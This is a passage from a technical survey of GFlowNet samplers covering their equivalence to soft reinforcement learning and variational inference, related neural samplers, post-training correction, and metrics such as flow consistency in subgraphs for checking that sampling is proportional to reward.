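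Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, generalize the result by showing that only the total correction over a trajectory matters. The correction can therefore be spread over the steps in any way and combined with rewards for unfinished objects. They also identify two cases in which the uncorrected agent already samples in proportion to reward. In the first, objects are built in a fixed order, so each has a single trajectory. In the second, every object has the same number of trajectories. For example, a string of n symbols whose positions can be filled in any order always has n! trajectories.

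Training with entropy coefficient λ is equivalent to raising the reward to the power β = 1/λ, provided the log P<sub>B</sub> terms are first multiplied by λ, as Tiapkin and colleagues recommend. At λ = 1/2, the agent should sample in proportion to R², which means drawing {a,b} 16 times out of 18, or 89%. Without the multiplication, halving λ also doubles the influence of the log P<sub>B</sub> terms, and the agent draws {a,b} only 80% of the time.

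### The same algorithms under two names

Several balance losses are older reinforcement learning algorithms applied to the corrected rewards. Path consistency learning, for example, requires the value at the start of any stretch of a trajectory to equal the value at its end plus the rewards and entropy terms along the way. Deleu and colleagues replace each value with λ times the log of the flow, which turns the path consistency loss into the subtrajectory balance loss multiplied by λ².

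| GFlowNet loss | Reinforcement learning counterpart |
|---|---|
| Subtrajectory balance | Path consistency learning |
| Trajectory balance | Path consistency learning on whole trajectories |
| Trajectory balance on the sampler's own trajectories | Policy gradient, with the estimate of log Z as a baseline |
| Detailed balance | Soft Q-learning with separate outputs for the value and the policy |
| Detailed balance without state flows, when every state is a finished object | Soft Q-learning with a network that outputs the policy |

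Experiments mostly agree with the algebra. Deleu and colleagues compared these pairs on three kinds of problem, including evolutionary trees built from six biological datasets. For the trees, they measured how well log-probability correlated with reward over 1,000 random trees. On the first dataset, the correlation was 0.78 for trajectory balance and 0.74 for path consistency learning, compared with 0.91 for detailed balance and 0.87 for soft Q-learning. Whether an algorithm used whole trajectories or single steps made more difference than the field it came from. On a smaller problem with six variables, though, the whole-trajectory pair did better.

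Tiapkin and colleagues also tested Munchausen DQN, a form of soft Q-learning that had no GFlowNet counterpart. On grids with a uniform backward policy, it approached the target distribution faster than trajectory, detailed or subtrajectory balance. On the molecule task, its probabilities followed the rewards more closely than those from trajectory or detailed balance, and about as closely as those from subtrajectory balance.

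These results weaken one of the original arguments for GFlowNets. In Bengio and colleagues' molecule experiment, reinforcement learning produced much less varied molecules than the GFlowNet did. But Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning agents had no intermediate rewards, and that their entropy coefficient was either below 1 or changed during training. This trained them towards a different distribution, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't learn to sample in proportion to reward.

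*Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) links these networks to reinforcement learning without an entropy bonus. It uses policy evaluation, which estimates how much reward a given policy collects, on a policy that acts at random. The example suggests why this can work. An agent chooses evenly among its options at each state, and its final reward is multiplied by the number of options it had at each step and by the backward probabilities. The four equally likely trajectories then give scaled rewards of 4, 4, 8 and 8. Their average is 6, the flow out of the empty set. The same calculation from {a} gives 3, which is its flow. In a large space, such averages would be very noisy, because a random agent rarely finds a high-reward object.

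### Learning how far off the current policy is

Tiapkin and colleagues show that, with the corrected rewards, the value of any policy under the objective above equals log Z minus the KL divergence between the policy's trajectory distribution and the target's. The gap between a policy's value and the maximum, log Z, therefore measures its sampling error. This gap is at least as large as the reverse KL between the distribution of finished objects and their target distribution.

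Suppose the policy in the example chooses uniformly among the available actions at every step. Its expected corrected reward is 0.35 and its entropy is 1.39, for a total of 1.73. The best possible total is log 6, or 1.79. The gap of 0.06 equals the reverse KL between the sampler's distribution (25%, 25%, 50%) and the correct one (17%, 17%, 67%).

Without Z we can't compute this gap in a large space, but we can train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value at every state, and use its estimates to improve the policy. Training alternates between the critic and the policy. The hard part is getting a reliable critic, and *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) addresses this problem.

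They start from the subtrajectory balance equation, replace the state flow by the exponential of the critic's output, and hold the forward policy fixed. In ordinary subtrajectory balance, the policy and the flow both change until the two sides agree on every stretch. With a frozen policy the sides generally can't agree on every stretch, only on average over the trajectories that the policy takes. Niu and colleagues prove that the critic satisfying this weaker condition has the value

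$$V(s)=\log F^{*}(s)-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_F(\text{rest of trajectory}\mid s)\,\|\,P_B(\text{rest of trajectory}\mid s)\bigr)$$

where F* is the correct flow. In the even-choice example, V({a}) is 1.04, against a correct log-flow of log 3, or 1.10. The critic then gives the direction for improvement. Stopping at {a} is worth 0.69 with its entropy term, which is 0.35 less than V({a}). Going on to {a,b} is worth 1.39, or 0.35 more. An update therefore makes the agent go on more often, and the two steps become equally valuable when the probability of going on is 2/3.

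Earlier critics for GFlowNets needed a fixed backward policy, or a separate phase to train it, and learned only from the current policy's trajectories. Niu and colleagues introduce a method that can train the backward policy together with the critic, and a version that learns from trajectories collected by another policy. They report more reliable training on grids, molecular and biological sequences, and causal graphs.

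### Variational inference

Variational inference, a method from statistics, can also be used to approximate this distribution. It starts with a family of distributions that are easy to sample and searches for the member closest to an intractable target, usually as measured by a KL divergence. A hierarchical version draws a chain of intermediate random variables before the final one. Deleu explains that such a model can be represented as a GFlowNet, and vice versa, with the partly built states as the intermediate variables.

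The target distribution covers only finished objects, but the backward policy extends it to trajectories. Let P<sub>F</sub>(τ) be the product of forward probabilities along a trajectory τ that ends in x, and P<sub>B</sub>(τ | x) the product of backward probabilities. The target probability of τ is R(x)P<sub>B</sub>(τ | x)/Z. A divergence between two trajectory distributions is never smaller than the same divergence between the distributions of their final objects, so reducing the trajectory divergence to zero also makes the sampler match the target over objects.

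Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and Variational Inference*, prove that trajectory balance on the sampler's own draws has the same average gradient as reverse KL, apart from a factor of two. The proof takes a few lines. The gradient of the reverse KL with respect to the forward policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_F}\left[\log\frac{P_F(\tau)}{R(x)P_B(\tau\mid x)}\;\nabla\log P_F(\tau)\right]$$

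Half the gradient of the trajectory balance loss has the same form, except that the logarithm also contains the learned Z:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_F}\left[\left(\log Z+\log\frac{P_F(\tau)}{R(x)P_B(\tau\mid x)}\right)\nabla\log P_F(\tau)\right]$$

The average of ∇log P<sub>F</sub>(τ) over the sampler's own draws is zero, because its probabilities always sum to one. The additional term therefore averages to zero whatever the current estimate of Z. It still makes individual updates less noisy, by removing most of what all trajectories have in common.

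The two methods differ when the trajectories come from a source other than the network being trained. As the previous section explained, a KL divergence needs importance weights for such data, but a balance loss does not. Whitammer and colleagues measured how those weights affect the error on causal graphs with five variables. There are about 29,000 such graphs, few enough to compute the correct distribution. The error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learned and correct distributions, which is symmetric and equals zero if they are identical.

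| Training method | Sampler's own trajectories | More exploratory trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 0.277 | 0.0005 |
| Reverse KL | 0.306 | 0.656 |

When trained on their own trajectories, trajectory balance and reverse KL performed about equally, as the proof predicts, but both did badly. Adding exploration cut the error of trajectory balance about five-hundredfold but doubled that of reverse KL. On molecules, reverse KL also did worse with exploration and importance weights than without exploration. So the practical advantage of GFlowNets over variational inference seems to come more from being able to learn from any trajectory than from the objective.

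### Missed peaks and filled valleys

On-policy trajectory balance has the same gradient as reverse KL, so it also penalizes a sampler only lightly for missing parts of the target distribution. Forward KL penalizes these omissions heavily but has a different weakness.

A target distribution over five cells in a row might have probabilities of 48%, 1%, 2%, 1% and 48%, with a peak at each end and a valley between them. A sampler that can't represent both the peaks and the valley might instead put 96% on the first cell and 1% on each of the others, or 20% on every cell.

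| Sampler | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Rényi divergence, α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak (96%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%) | 0.62 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| Even spread (20% each) | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Reverse KL is lower for the sampler that has almost lost a peak, which is why people call it mode-seeking. It averages over the sampler's draws, so the lost peak has a weight of 0.01. Forward KL averages over the target's draws, so the same peak has a weight of 0.48 and accounts for most of the total. Forward KL is therefore mode-covering, but the evenly spread sampler draws valley cells 60% of the time, although they have only 4% of the target probability. If high-reward objects are rare, such a sampler produces many mediocre samples. Both divergences are zero when the sampler matches the target exactly, so the choice between them matters when the network is too limited to do that or training stops early.

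The last column belongs to a family of divergences with an adjustable parameter α:

$$\mathcal{R}_\alpha(P_F\,\|\,P_B)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_{\tau}P_F(\tau)^{\alpha}\,P_B(\tau)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here P<sub>B</sub>(τ) is the target probability of the trajectory. The divergence becomes reverse KL as α approaches 1. Larger values of α make it more mode-seeking, and large negative values make it strongly mode-covering. At α = 1/2 it is symmetric in the two distributions and has nearly the same value for the samplers in the table.

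In Whitammer and colleagues' test on a 128 × 128 grid with four peaks, the methods that trained the sampler with forward KL found all the peaks sooner but modelled them imprecisely, so the learned distribution had a texture where the target was flat. Trajectory balance ended closer to the target than forward or reverse KL. On molecules, forward KL failed almost completely, with no setting giving an average correlation with the reward above 0.1.

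*On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* disputes what this implies about divergences. It attributes the poor results to noisy and biased gradient estimates, and proposes a less noisy one. For each trajectory, the estimate compares the log-ratio with the average over the *other* trajectories in the batch, and so avoids the bias that comes from including a trajectory in its own baseline. With this estimate and a fixed computing budget, divergences matched or beat trajectory balance:

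| Task (lower error is better) | Trajectory balance | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary trees | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Sequences | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sets | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mixture of Gaussians (continuous) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The error is twice the total variation distance in the first three rows and a Jensen–Shannon divergence in the last. Each number is the average of three runs, and some of the spreads are wide. Forward KL's 0.09, for example, has an uncertainty of 0.10. Rényi and the related Tsallis divergences, with α = 1/2, gave results between the extremes. On sequences, reverse KL probably beat trajectory balance because its gradients were less noisy. The two methods' average gradients match on the sampler's own draws, so a better objective can't explain the gain.

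But better estimates don't restore the full theoretical advantage of forward KL, because they still come from reweighted samples, and a peak that none of the samples reaches has no effect on training.

### Neural samplers from outside the GFlowNet literature

**Variational autoregressive networks** are the simplest neural samplers for discrete objects. Physicists have used them for systems such as lattices of up-or-down spins. The network takes the variables in a fixed order and gives the probability of each one conditional on the earlier ones. Training minimizes reverse KL on the network's own samples. Each object has exactly one trajectory, so there is no path-count bias, and the product of the conditional probabilities is the object's exact probability under the network.

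That exactness requires an order for the object's parts. Text has a natural order, but a molecule's fragments and a graph's edges don't, and a poor choice can make the conditional probabilities hard to learn. The training objective is also mode-seeking, so a network that learns to produce lattices with mostly "up" spins may never produce the mirror-image lattices with mostly "down" spins.

**Discrete diffusion samplers** learn to undo a process that gradually destroys an object. In masked diffusion, the process hides randomly chosen symbols one at a time until none is visible, and the sampler starts from a fully masked string and fills in the symbols. Training usually means masking real examples and having the network restore them. With only a reward function there are no real examples, so training has to compare two values for each whole path from masked to finished string. One is the path's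 probability under the filling network, and the other is its target weight, which is the reward of the finished string times the probability of the masking steps.

Masked diffusion has the set-up of trajectory balance, with masking as a fixed backward policy. Masking symbols one at a time in random order is the uniform backward policy that Zhang and colleagues analysed for bit strings. Other diffusion processes replace symbols at random, so the same string can come up twice, but including the step number in each state removes these loops. Diffusion models can save time by filling in several positions at once. The network chooses the symbols within such a step independently, so it needs more steps to represent how they depend on one another.

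**Generative marginalization models**, which date from 2024, learn the marginal probability of any partly masked string as well as the conditional probabilities. The marginal is the total probability of all the ways to fill in the masked positions. We can write the three sets from the example as the strings 10, 01 and 11, where the first digit records whether a is present and the second whether b is, and exclude 00. The marginal of a 1 followed by a mask is the combined probability of 10 and 11, which is 5/6. The conditional probability of a 1 in the second position, given a 1 in the first, is 4/5. Multiplying the two gives 2/3, the correct probability of {a,b}.

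Training combines a reverse KL with a consistency loss, which penalizes differences between the product of a marginal and a conditional and the next marginal, for randomly chosen orders and positions. After training, the network can give the probability of an object, or of any part of one, in a single run, but this probability is accurate only as far as the consistency conditions hold. Multiplying the conditional probabilities in a given order gives the actual probability of generating the object in that order, but this takes one run per symbol.

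da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026), in *Particle GFlowNets*, prove that these models are GFlowNets that receive the construction order as an input. The unnormalized marginal is the flow, and the consistency loss is detailed balance. With the order given, each partial string has only one parent, so the backward policy has nothing to decide. This is why "1, masked" has a flow of 5 whereas {a}, in the version without a fixed order, had 3.

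Marginalization models get training data faster than methods that build each object from scratch. They keep a finished string, mask part of it, fill that part in again with the current network, and carry the result over to the next update. The number of network runs per update therefore doesn't grow with the length of the string. This approach requires objects with a fixed set of positions, which excludes most graphs.

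**Particle GFlowNets** extend it to such objects. A graph can have many parents, depending on which piece is removed, so da Silva and colleagues use a backward policy to randomly choose the piece. The method can also learn this policy. They keep a persistent population of finished objects, partly dismantle and rebuild them, and train on those steps with detailed balance.

Successive objects in such a chain resemble one another, and training slows if they become too alike. The method monitors this with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between parallel chains with the variation within them to detect when they haven't mixed. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, the method refreshes the chains. da Silva and colleagues report much faster training where building an object takes more compute than scoring it, which is typical for long constructions. A user can choose between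 independent samples built from scratch and correlated samples from the chain, which take less compute.

**Path-dependent samplers** change the network itself. A GFlowNet's policy takes only the current state as input, and some networks can't distinguish states or steps that need different probabilities. In *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference*, da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou give an example with a partly built graph to which either of two edges can be added. A common type of graph network computes identical features for both edges, so it must add them with equal probability. If the target probabilities are 90% and 10%, the sampler's total variation distance from the target is 0.4, however long it trains.

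Their remedy is a memory that the network updates at every step. The two edges lead to nodes that changed at different times, so a policy that remembers its trajectory can tell them apart. In their experiment, it matched every split they tried from 10/90 to 90/10. They prove the gain only for restricted policies (linear ones and certain graph networks). Bengio and colleagues showed that, in principle, a policy without memory can sample any target exactly, so a more expressive network could be an alternative. The balance losses also need small changes, because the policy now depends on the memory as well as the state.

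### Correcting a sampler after training

None of these methods reaches its target exactly, but the reward function remains available after training, and we can use it to correct the samples. Importance weighting keeps all the draws and counts some more than others. The weight of a trajectory is

$$w(\tau)=\frac{R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)}{P_F(\tau)}$$

If the sampler can take every trajectory, the average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, and weighted averages over the draws approach the correct averages under the target. In the example, the policy that chooses evenly gives weights of 4 for {a}, 4 for {b} and 8 for either order of {a,b}, the same numbers that the random agent collected earlier. The average is 6, and {a,b} receives (8 + 8)/24 of the total weight, the correct 2/3. When trajectory balance holds exactly, every weight equals Z, so the draws need no reweighting.

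The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the usual summary of how much correction the draws need. Here it is 3.6 for four draws, one of each trajectory. It can fall very quickly as constructions get longer. Suppose the log-weight picks up an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each of 100 steps. Its total standard deviation is then 1, and the effective sample size is about 37% of the number of draws. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per step, it drops below 2%.

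A good effective sample size can also be misleading. The previous section described a sampler that never adds b before a, yet satisfies trajectory balance on every trajectory it draws. Its weights all equal 4, so its effective sample size is perfect, but the estimate of Z is 4 instead of 6, and the reweighted samples still contain {a,b} only half the time.

If we know the probability q(x) of each object, summed over all its orders, we can use the weight R(x)/q(x) instead. The faulty sampler draws {a}, {b} and {a,b} with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the weights are 4, 4 and 8, and these do correct it. With these weights, the sampler has to reach every object but not every trajectory. When an object has many construction orders, we can estimate q(x) by taking x apart at random many times and averaging P<sub>F</sub>(τ)/P<sub>B</sub>(τ | x), but the estimate will be poor if the sampler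 favours orders that this procedure seldom tries. An object that the sampler never produces gets no weight under either formula.

A Markov chain corrects the trained network's errors by rejecting some of its samples. The chain keeps a current sample, draws a new one from the network, and accepts it with probability min(1, w<sub>new</sub>/w<sub>current</sub>); otherwise, it repeats the current one. With the weights above, the chain always accepts a move from {a} to {a,b} and accepts the reverse move half the time. In the long run, it visits objects in the right proportions, provided the sampler can reach every trajectory. If the chain lands on a trajectory with a weight far above the rest, it can stay there for a very long time.

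A chain that repeatedly dismantles and rebuilds an object, as Particle GFlowNets do, settles on the distribution its learned policies imply, including their errors, unless it has a rejection step. To sample from the true target, the chain must compare the rewards of the old and new objects, and the probabilities of the move in both directions, before accepting it.

| Sampler | Exact probability of a sample? | Can it learn from other policies' trajectories? | Cost of a sample | Correction afterward |
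|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet, or soft reinforcement learning with corrected rewards | Only with one construction order per object; otherwise an estimate | Yes, without weights for balance losses and soft Q-learning | One network run per step | Weights or rejection on trajectories |
| Policy-based GFlowNet with a critic | As above | Yes, in the offline version | One run per step | As above |
| Hierarchical variational inference | As above | Only with importance weights | One run per step | As above |
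| Variational autoregressive network | Yes | With weights under reverse KL; without them under a balance loss | One run per variable | Weights or rejection on objects |
| Masked diffusion sampler | Usually an estimate | Depends on the loss | One run per unmasking step | Weights or rejection on paths |
| Generative marginalization model | One run gives the network's estimate; one run per variable gives the exact value for a fixed order | Yes for the consistency loss | One run per variable, or less for correlated samples | Weights or rejection on objects |
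| Particle GFlowNet | Only with one construction order per object; otherwise an estimate | Yes, from its persistent chain | One run per step, or less for correlated samples | Weights or rejection on trajectories |
| Path-dependent sampler | As above | Yes, with the adapted balance losses | One run per step, plus a memory update | As above |

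## How can one measure whether a trained sampler matches its target?

The obvious test is to compare the sampler's probability of producing an object x with its target probability, R(x)/Z. In a large space we can't compute either probability exactly, because Z is a sum over all objects and the sampler's probability is a sum over all the trajectories that end in x. Bengio and colleagues call the second difficulty the many-paths problem. For instance, a causal graph with ten edges can be built one edge at a time in about 3.6 million orders.

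If each object has a single trajectory, as with strings written from left to right, the probability of sampling it is the product of the step probabilities. In a small space with many trajectories per object, we can work forward through the states, adding up the probability that arrives at each one. Deleu finds this impractical for causal graphs with seven or more variables, since there are already over a billion graphs with seven.

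We could also draw many samples and count them. Tiapkin, Agarkov and colleagues (2025) do this in *gfnx*, a software library for training and testing GFlowNets, on a four-dimensional grid with 160,000 cells. They compare the target with the frequencies of the last 200,000 objects sampled during training. Even an exact sampler gets a nonzero total variation distance this way, because random counts don't match the probabilities perfectly, so they report an exact sampler's score for reference, which should be about 0.11 with their rewards. In a space of 10<sup>16</sup> molecules, a million draws from an exact sampler would miss nearly every molecule, and the distance could be close to 1.

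### Estimating the probability of one object

The standard way around the many-paths problem is the estimate mentioned in the previous section, which takes the finished object apart at random several times and averages the ratio of forward to backward probabilities. It works because we can rewrite q(x), the sampler's probability of producing x, as an average over trajectories:

$$q(x)=\sum_{\tau\to x}P_F(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_B(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_B(\tau\mid x)}\right]$$

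The second step multiplies and divides each term by P<sub>B</sub>(τ | x), which turns the sum into an average over ways of dismantling x.

The faulty sampler from earlier sections never adds b before a but draws {a,b} half the time. With an even backward policy, the ratio is 1 for the order "a, then b" and 0 for the other order, so the average approaches the correct 1/2 as the number of dismantlings grows. With only ten dismantlings, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.16.

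Tiapkin and colleagues use ten dismantlings per object in their test on bit strings. Any backward policy that can produce every order would give the right average, but they use the one from the forward policy's training because it makes the estimate less noisy. If trajectory balance holds exactly, the ratio of forward to backward probability is the same for every order, so one dismantling is enough.

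The estimate is therefore noisiest for the samplers furthest from balance. Deleu warns that its variance can be large because an object has many trajectories with widely differing forward probabilities. An object with 20 parts that can come in any order has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders. If the sampler strongly prefers a small share of them, ten random dismantlings will usually miss those orders and the estimate will be far too low, though occasionally it will be far too high. The estimate is unbiased, but its logarithm, which researchers usually plot against the log-reward, is too low on average.

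### Four samplers and four scores

Even with good estimates of q(x), we still don't know Z, so researchers have relied on scores that don't need it. We can show what these scores can miss using the three objects A, B and C from the first section, which have rewards 10, 9 and 1. We count A and B as modes. The rank correlation compares the order of the probabilities with the order of the rewards. The accuracy score is the sampler's average reward as a percentage of the average under exact sampling (9.1 here), capped at 100%.

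| Sampler | Probabilities of A, B, C | Modes found | Rank correlation | Accuracy score | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 50%, 45%, 5% | 2 of 2 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Too flat (samples in proportion to R<sup>0.5</sup>) | 44%, 42%, 14% | 2 of 2 | 1 | 91% | 0.09 |
| Too greedy (samples in proportion to R<sup>4</sup>) | 60%, 40%, 0.006% | 2 of 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.10 |
| Never draws B | 90%, 0%, 10% | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.45 |

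The greedy sampler gets a perfect result on everything except TV, which we can't compute in a large space.

**Number of modes found.** Researchers usually count every mode visited at least once during training. The count therefore measures how well training explored, and is weak evidence of how often the final sampler returns to each mode. It also depends heavily on how a mode is defined. Bengio and colleagues counted more than 1,500 molecular skeletons above a reward of 8, but only a little over 500 modes above a reward of 7 when they required each mode to be sufficiently unlike those already on the list.

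Mode counts can also fail to distinguish better samplers from worse ones. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) compares training methods on a 17 × 17 grid whose target has eight bumps, which count as 29 modes at the chosen threshold. Every method found all 29, but those using the natural gradient, which accounts for how much each update changes the sampler's distribution, reduced TV faster. Their final average log-reward was about −1.1, compared with about −1.4 for the others. Average log-reward isn't sufficient either, since a sampler that produced only the highest-reward objects would score highest.

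The average reward of the best samples ignores all the other samples, so a method that only maximizes reward could score well without sampling in proportion to reward. After a million molecules, the ten best from Bengio and colleagues' GFlowNet had an average reward of 8.45, compared with 8.25 for PPO, a reinforcement learning method. That difference is small, although PPO's best thousand molecules were much more alike than the GFlowNet's.

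**The correlation between log-probability and log-reward** comes closer to testing the sampler's actual purpose, and with the backward estimate we can compute it in large spaces. But *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) points out that the rank correlation can be 1.0 for a sampler that doesn't match the target. The table shows this for samplers that draw in proportion to the reward raised to the power 0.5 or 4. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the logarithms has the same problem, because it is exactly 1 for any sampler that draws in proportion to a positive power of the reward.

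The choice of test objects also matters. For 120-bit strings, Tiapkin and colleagues take each of the 60 reference strings that define the reward and flip every number of random bits from 0 to 119, which gives 7,200 test strings with a wide range of rewards. This requires already knowing where the modes are. For evolutionary trees, they use 32 sampled at random. A correlation of 0.9 on 32 trees would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.95.

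### The slope of 0.58

The correlation between log-probability and log-reward does not measure the slope of the line relating them. If log-probability rises by one unit for each unit of log-reward, the sampler draws in proportion to reward. If the slope is lower, the sampler's distribution is too flat, and if it is higher, the sampler favors high-reward objects too strongly.

In 2021, Bengio and colleagues plotted the network's flow into each of the last 5,000 molecules from one training run against the molecule's target weight, which was its reward raised to the 10th power. On logarithmic axes, the fitted line had a slope of 0.58, and the correlation was 0.69. At this slope, a molecule with 100 times the target weight of another gets only about 14 times the flow, since 100<sup>0.58</sup> ≈ 14. On average, the network behaved as if the exponent were 5.8 instead of 10.

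Their explanation was that the network underestimates high rewards because it rarely visits the objects that have them. Shen and colleagues cite the slope as a sign that the sampler draws low-reward molecules too often.

The exact figure deserves little weight. The plot shows the network's predicted flow, which is proportional to the sampling probability only if flow is conserved everywhere, and the training loss never reached zero. The correlation is 0.69, so the line accounts for only about half of the variation in log-flow, and individual molecules could be far from it. The 5,000 molecules also came from the sampler itself, so the plot contains no information about molecules that the sampler neglected.

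### Comparing average rewards

Shen and colleagues wanted a test that used the sampler's actual draws. They chose five tasks small enough to enumerate, so that they could compute the average reward under exact sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[R]=\sum_x \frac{R(x)}{Z}\,R(x)=\frac{\sum_x R(x)^2}{Z}$$

They then compared it with the average reward of the samples during training. The comparison needs no estimate of q(x). They also computed the Anderson–Darling statistic, which measures how well the whole distribution of sampled rewards fits the target distribution of rewards. It agreed closely with the error in the average (median R² of 0.87), so they mostly reported the average. These are their results for plain trajectory balance, over three runs per task:

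| Task | Number of objects | Average reward, as a share of the target's | Training rounds needed to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags of 13 letters | about 100 billion | 100% | 13,820 |
| DNA strings binding SIX6 | 65,536 | 98.0% | not reached |
| DNA strings binding PHO4 | 1,048,576 | 78.3% | not reached |
| Small molecules (QM9) | 58,765 | 100% | 8,405 |
| Molecules binding sEH | 34,012,224 | 100% | 45,840 |

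On all five tasks, the samplers started well below the target average and approached it slowly. On the SIX6 task, the average still fell short after 50,000 rounds of 16 samples, which gave 800,000 draws from a space one-twelfth that size. Shen and colleagues conclude that the main practical difficulty in training is reducing the probability of low-reward objects. An untrained network chooses almost at random, and low-reward objects far outnumber the rest. They note that molecules that bind ten times as strongly can be more than a thousand times rarer.

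An average reward below the target's is good evidence of a mismatch, but an equal average is only weak evidence of a match. Shen and colleagues warn that the two averages can agree even if the sampler has the wrong probability for every object. The Anderson–Darling statistic detects some mismatches that the average misses, such as the sampler in the earlier table that never draws B. But it also uses only rewards, so it can't detect that a sampler produces just fifty of a hundred equally good modes, because the distribution of rewards is exactly right.

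### Bounds on the partition function, and local checks

Another family of measures uses the trajectory weights from the previous section, w(τ) = R(x)P<sub>B</sub>(τ | x)/P<sub>F</sub>(τ), which all equal Z when the sampler is exact. *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026) reports two averages of log w, one over the sampler's own trajectories and one over the target's. They bound log Z from below and above:

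$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_F}[\log w(\tau)]}_{\text{evidence lower bound (ELBO)}}\;\le\;\log Z\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p,\;\tau\sim P_B(\cdot\mid x)}[\log w(\tau)]}_{\text{evidence upper bound (EUBO)}}$$

The lower bound is below log Z by the reverse KL divergence between the trajectory distributions, and the upper bound is above it by the forward KL. The gap between the bounds is therefore the sum of the two divergences, which is zero only for an exact sampler.

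The lower bound alone can be close to log Z even when the sampler misses modes. In the first section's example of a sampler that covers only half of a hundred equal modes, the lower bound is 0.69 below log Z. For the 120-bit strings, log Z is more than 80, so a gap of that size would lower the bound by less than 1%. The upper bound for the example sampler would be infinite.

But the upper bound requires samples from the target, which one can almost never get outside small test problems. For Sudoku puzzles, where no target samples were available, *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* uses an importance-weighted estimate, which still misses any mode that none of the samples reach.

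A single number for the whole space can also hide where the errors are. *GFlowState*, the visualization tool by Holeczek and colleagues, groups similar objects and shows the correlation between probability and reward within each group. It also compares the number of samples in each group with a validation set, which should cover the full range of rewards, not just high ones. In a test on a 20 × 20 grid with four peaks, the sampler stayed around the peak nearest the start for roughly its first 4,500 iterations. A score computed only on its samples from that period would have given no information about the other three peaks. After training, the loss was highest in the low-reward centre, which the sampler rarely visits.

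*Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows the same kind of local error on a target made of rings. A GFlowNet trained with random exploratory steps draws too often from a region it already models well and misrepresents other high-probability regions.

### Flow consistency in subgraphs

Da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, propose a measure that tests proportionality directly and doesn't need Z. They draw a small set S of objects, rescale the sampler's probabilities so that they sum to one within S, do the same with the rewards, and compute the total variation distance between the two. Flow consistency in subgraphs, or FCS, is the average of this distance over many random sets:

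$$\mathrm{FCS}=\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x\in S}\left|\frac{q(x)}{\sum_{y\in S}q(y)}-\frac{R(x)}{\sum_{y\in S}R(y)}\right|\right]$$

We can compute it for the sampler that never draws B, using sets of two objects:

| Set | Sampler's shares | Reward shares | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100%, 0% | 53%, 47% | 0.47 |
| A and C | 90%, 10% | 91%, 9% | 0.01 |
| B and C | 0%, 100% | 90%, 10% | 0.90 |

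The average is 0.46, close to the true TV of 0.45. The flat sampler gets 0.10 and the greedy sampler 0.09, so FCS, unlike the accuracy score, detects both sampling that is too flat and sampling that is too greedy.

Da Silva and colleagues prove that FCS is zero exactly when TV is zero, provided that the sets have at least two objects and every set of the chosen size can be selected. If the shares match within every set, all the probability ratios match, so the sampler draws in proportion to reward. FCS compares pairwise ratios when the sets have two objects and equals TV when the set is the whole space.

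Da Silva and colleagues tested FCS by comparing it with TV on tasks where exact TV was feasible to compute. The rank correlation between the two was 0.99 for generating sets and 0.90 for sequences, and FCS took up to a thousand times less computation. This is good evidence that FCS ranks samplers correctly, at least on problems of this kind. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test specialized applications such as molecules and language.

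Their statistical guarantee is much weaker than the correlations. It bounds TV by the measured average plus two other terms. Their experiments on sets used 32 batches of up to 128 objects. With 32 batches and 95% confidence, one of these terms is 0.43, while TV is at most 1. The other is proportional to the number of objects in the whole space and includes the largest mismatch over any set of the chosen size, which nobody can compute in a large space.

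FCS also depends on q(x). When objects have many construction orders and q(x) is infeasible to calculate exactly, the noise in its backward estimate carries over to FCS. The sets come from batches of trajectories drawn with a fixed policy, so regions that this policy rarely reaches have little effect on the result.

### When the usual scores rank the wrong samplers first

Da Silva and colleagues used FCS to re-examine two training methods that had done well on the usual scores, forward-looking (FL) and learning energy decompositions (LED) GFlowNets. Both try to speed up training by providing a signal at every step instead of only at the end. They do this by splitting log R(x) into contributions from individual steps. FL computes the contributions with a hand-written formula for unfinished objects, whereas LED learns them.

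The network then has to learn only the leftover part of the flow, F̃, and this must equal 1 at every finished object. If the code doesn't enforce that constraint, the loss can be zero on every step while the sampler follows

$$q(x)\propto R(x)\,\tilde F(x)$$

The loss does not determine F̃(x), so different runs can end with different samplers. If F̃(x) equaled R(x), for instance, the sampler would draw objects in proportion to R(x)², favoring high-reward objects much more strongly than its target does.

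The unconstrained versions found more modes and better top-100 samples than a correct GFlowNet trained with trajectory balance. They also got perfect accuracy scores:

| Task | LED, unconstrained | FL, unconstrained | Trajectory balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Bags | 100% | 100% | 81.4% |
| DNA strings binding PHO4 | 100% | not run | 97.0% |

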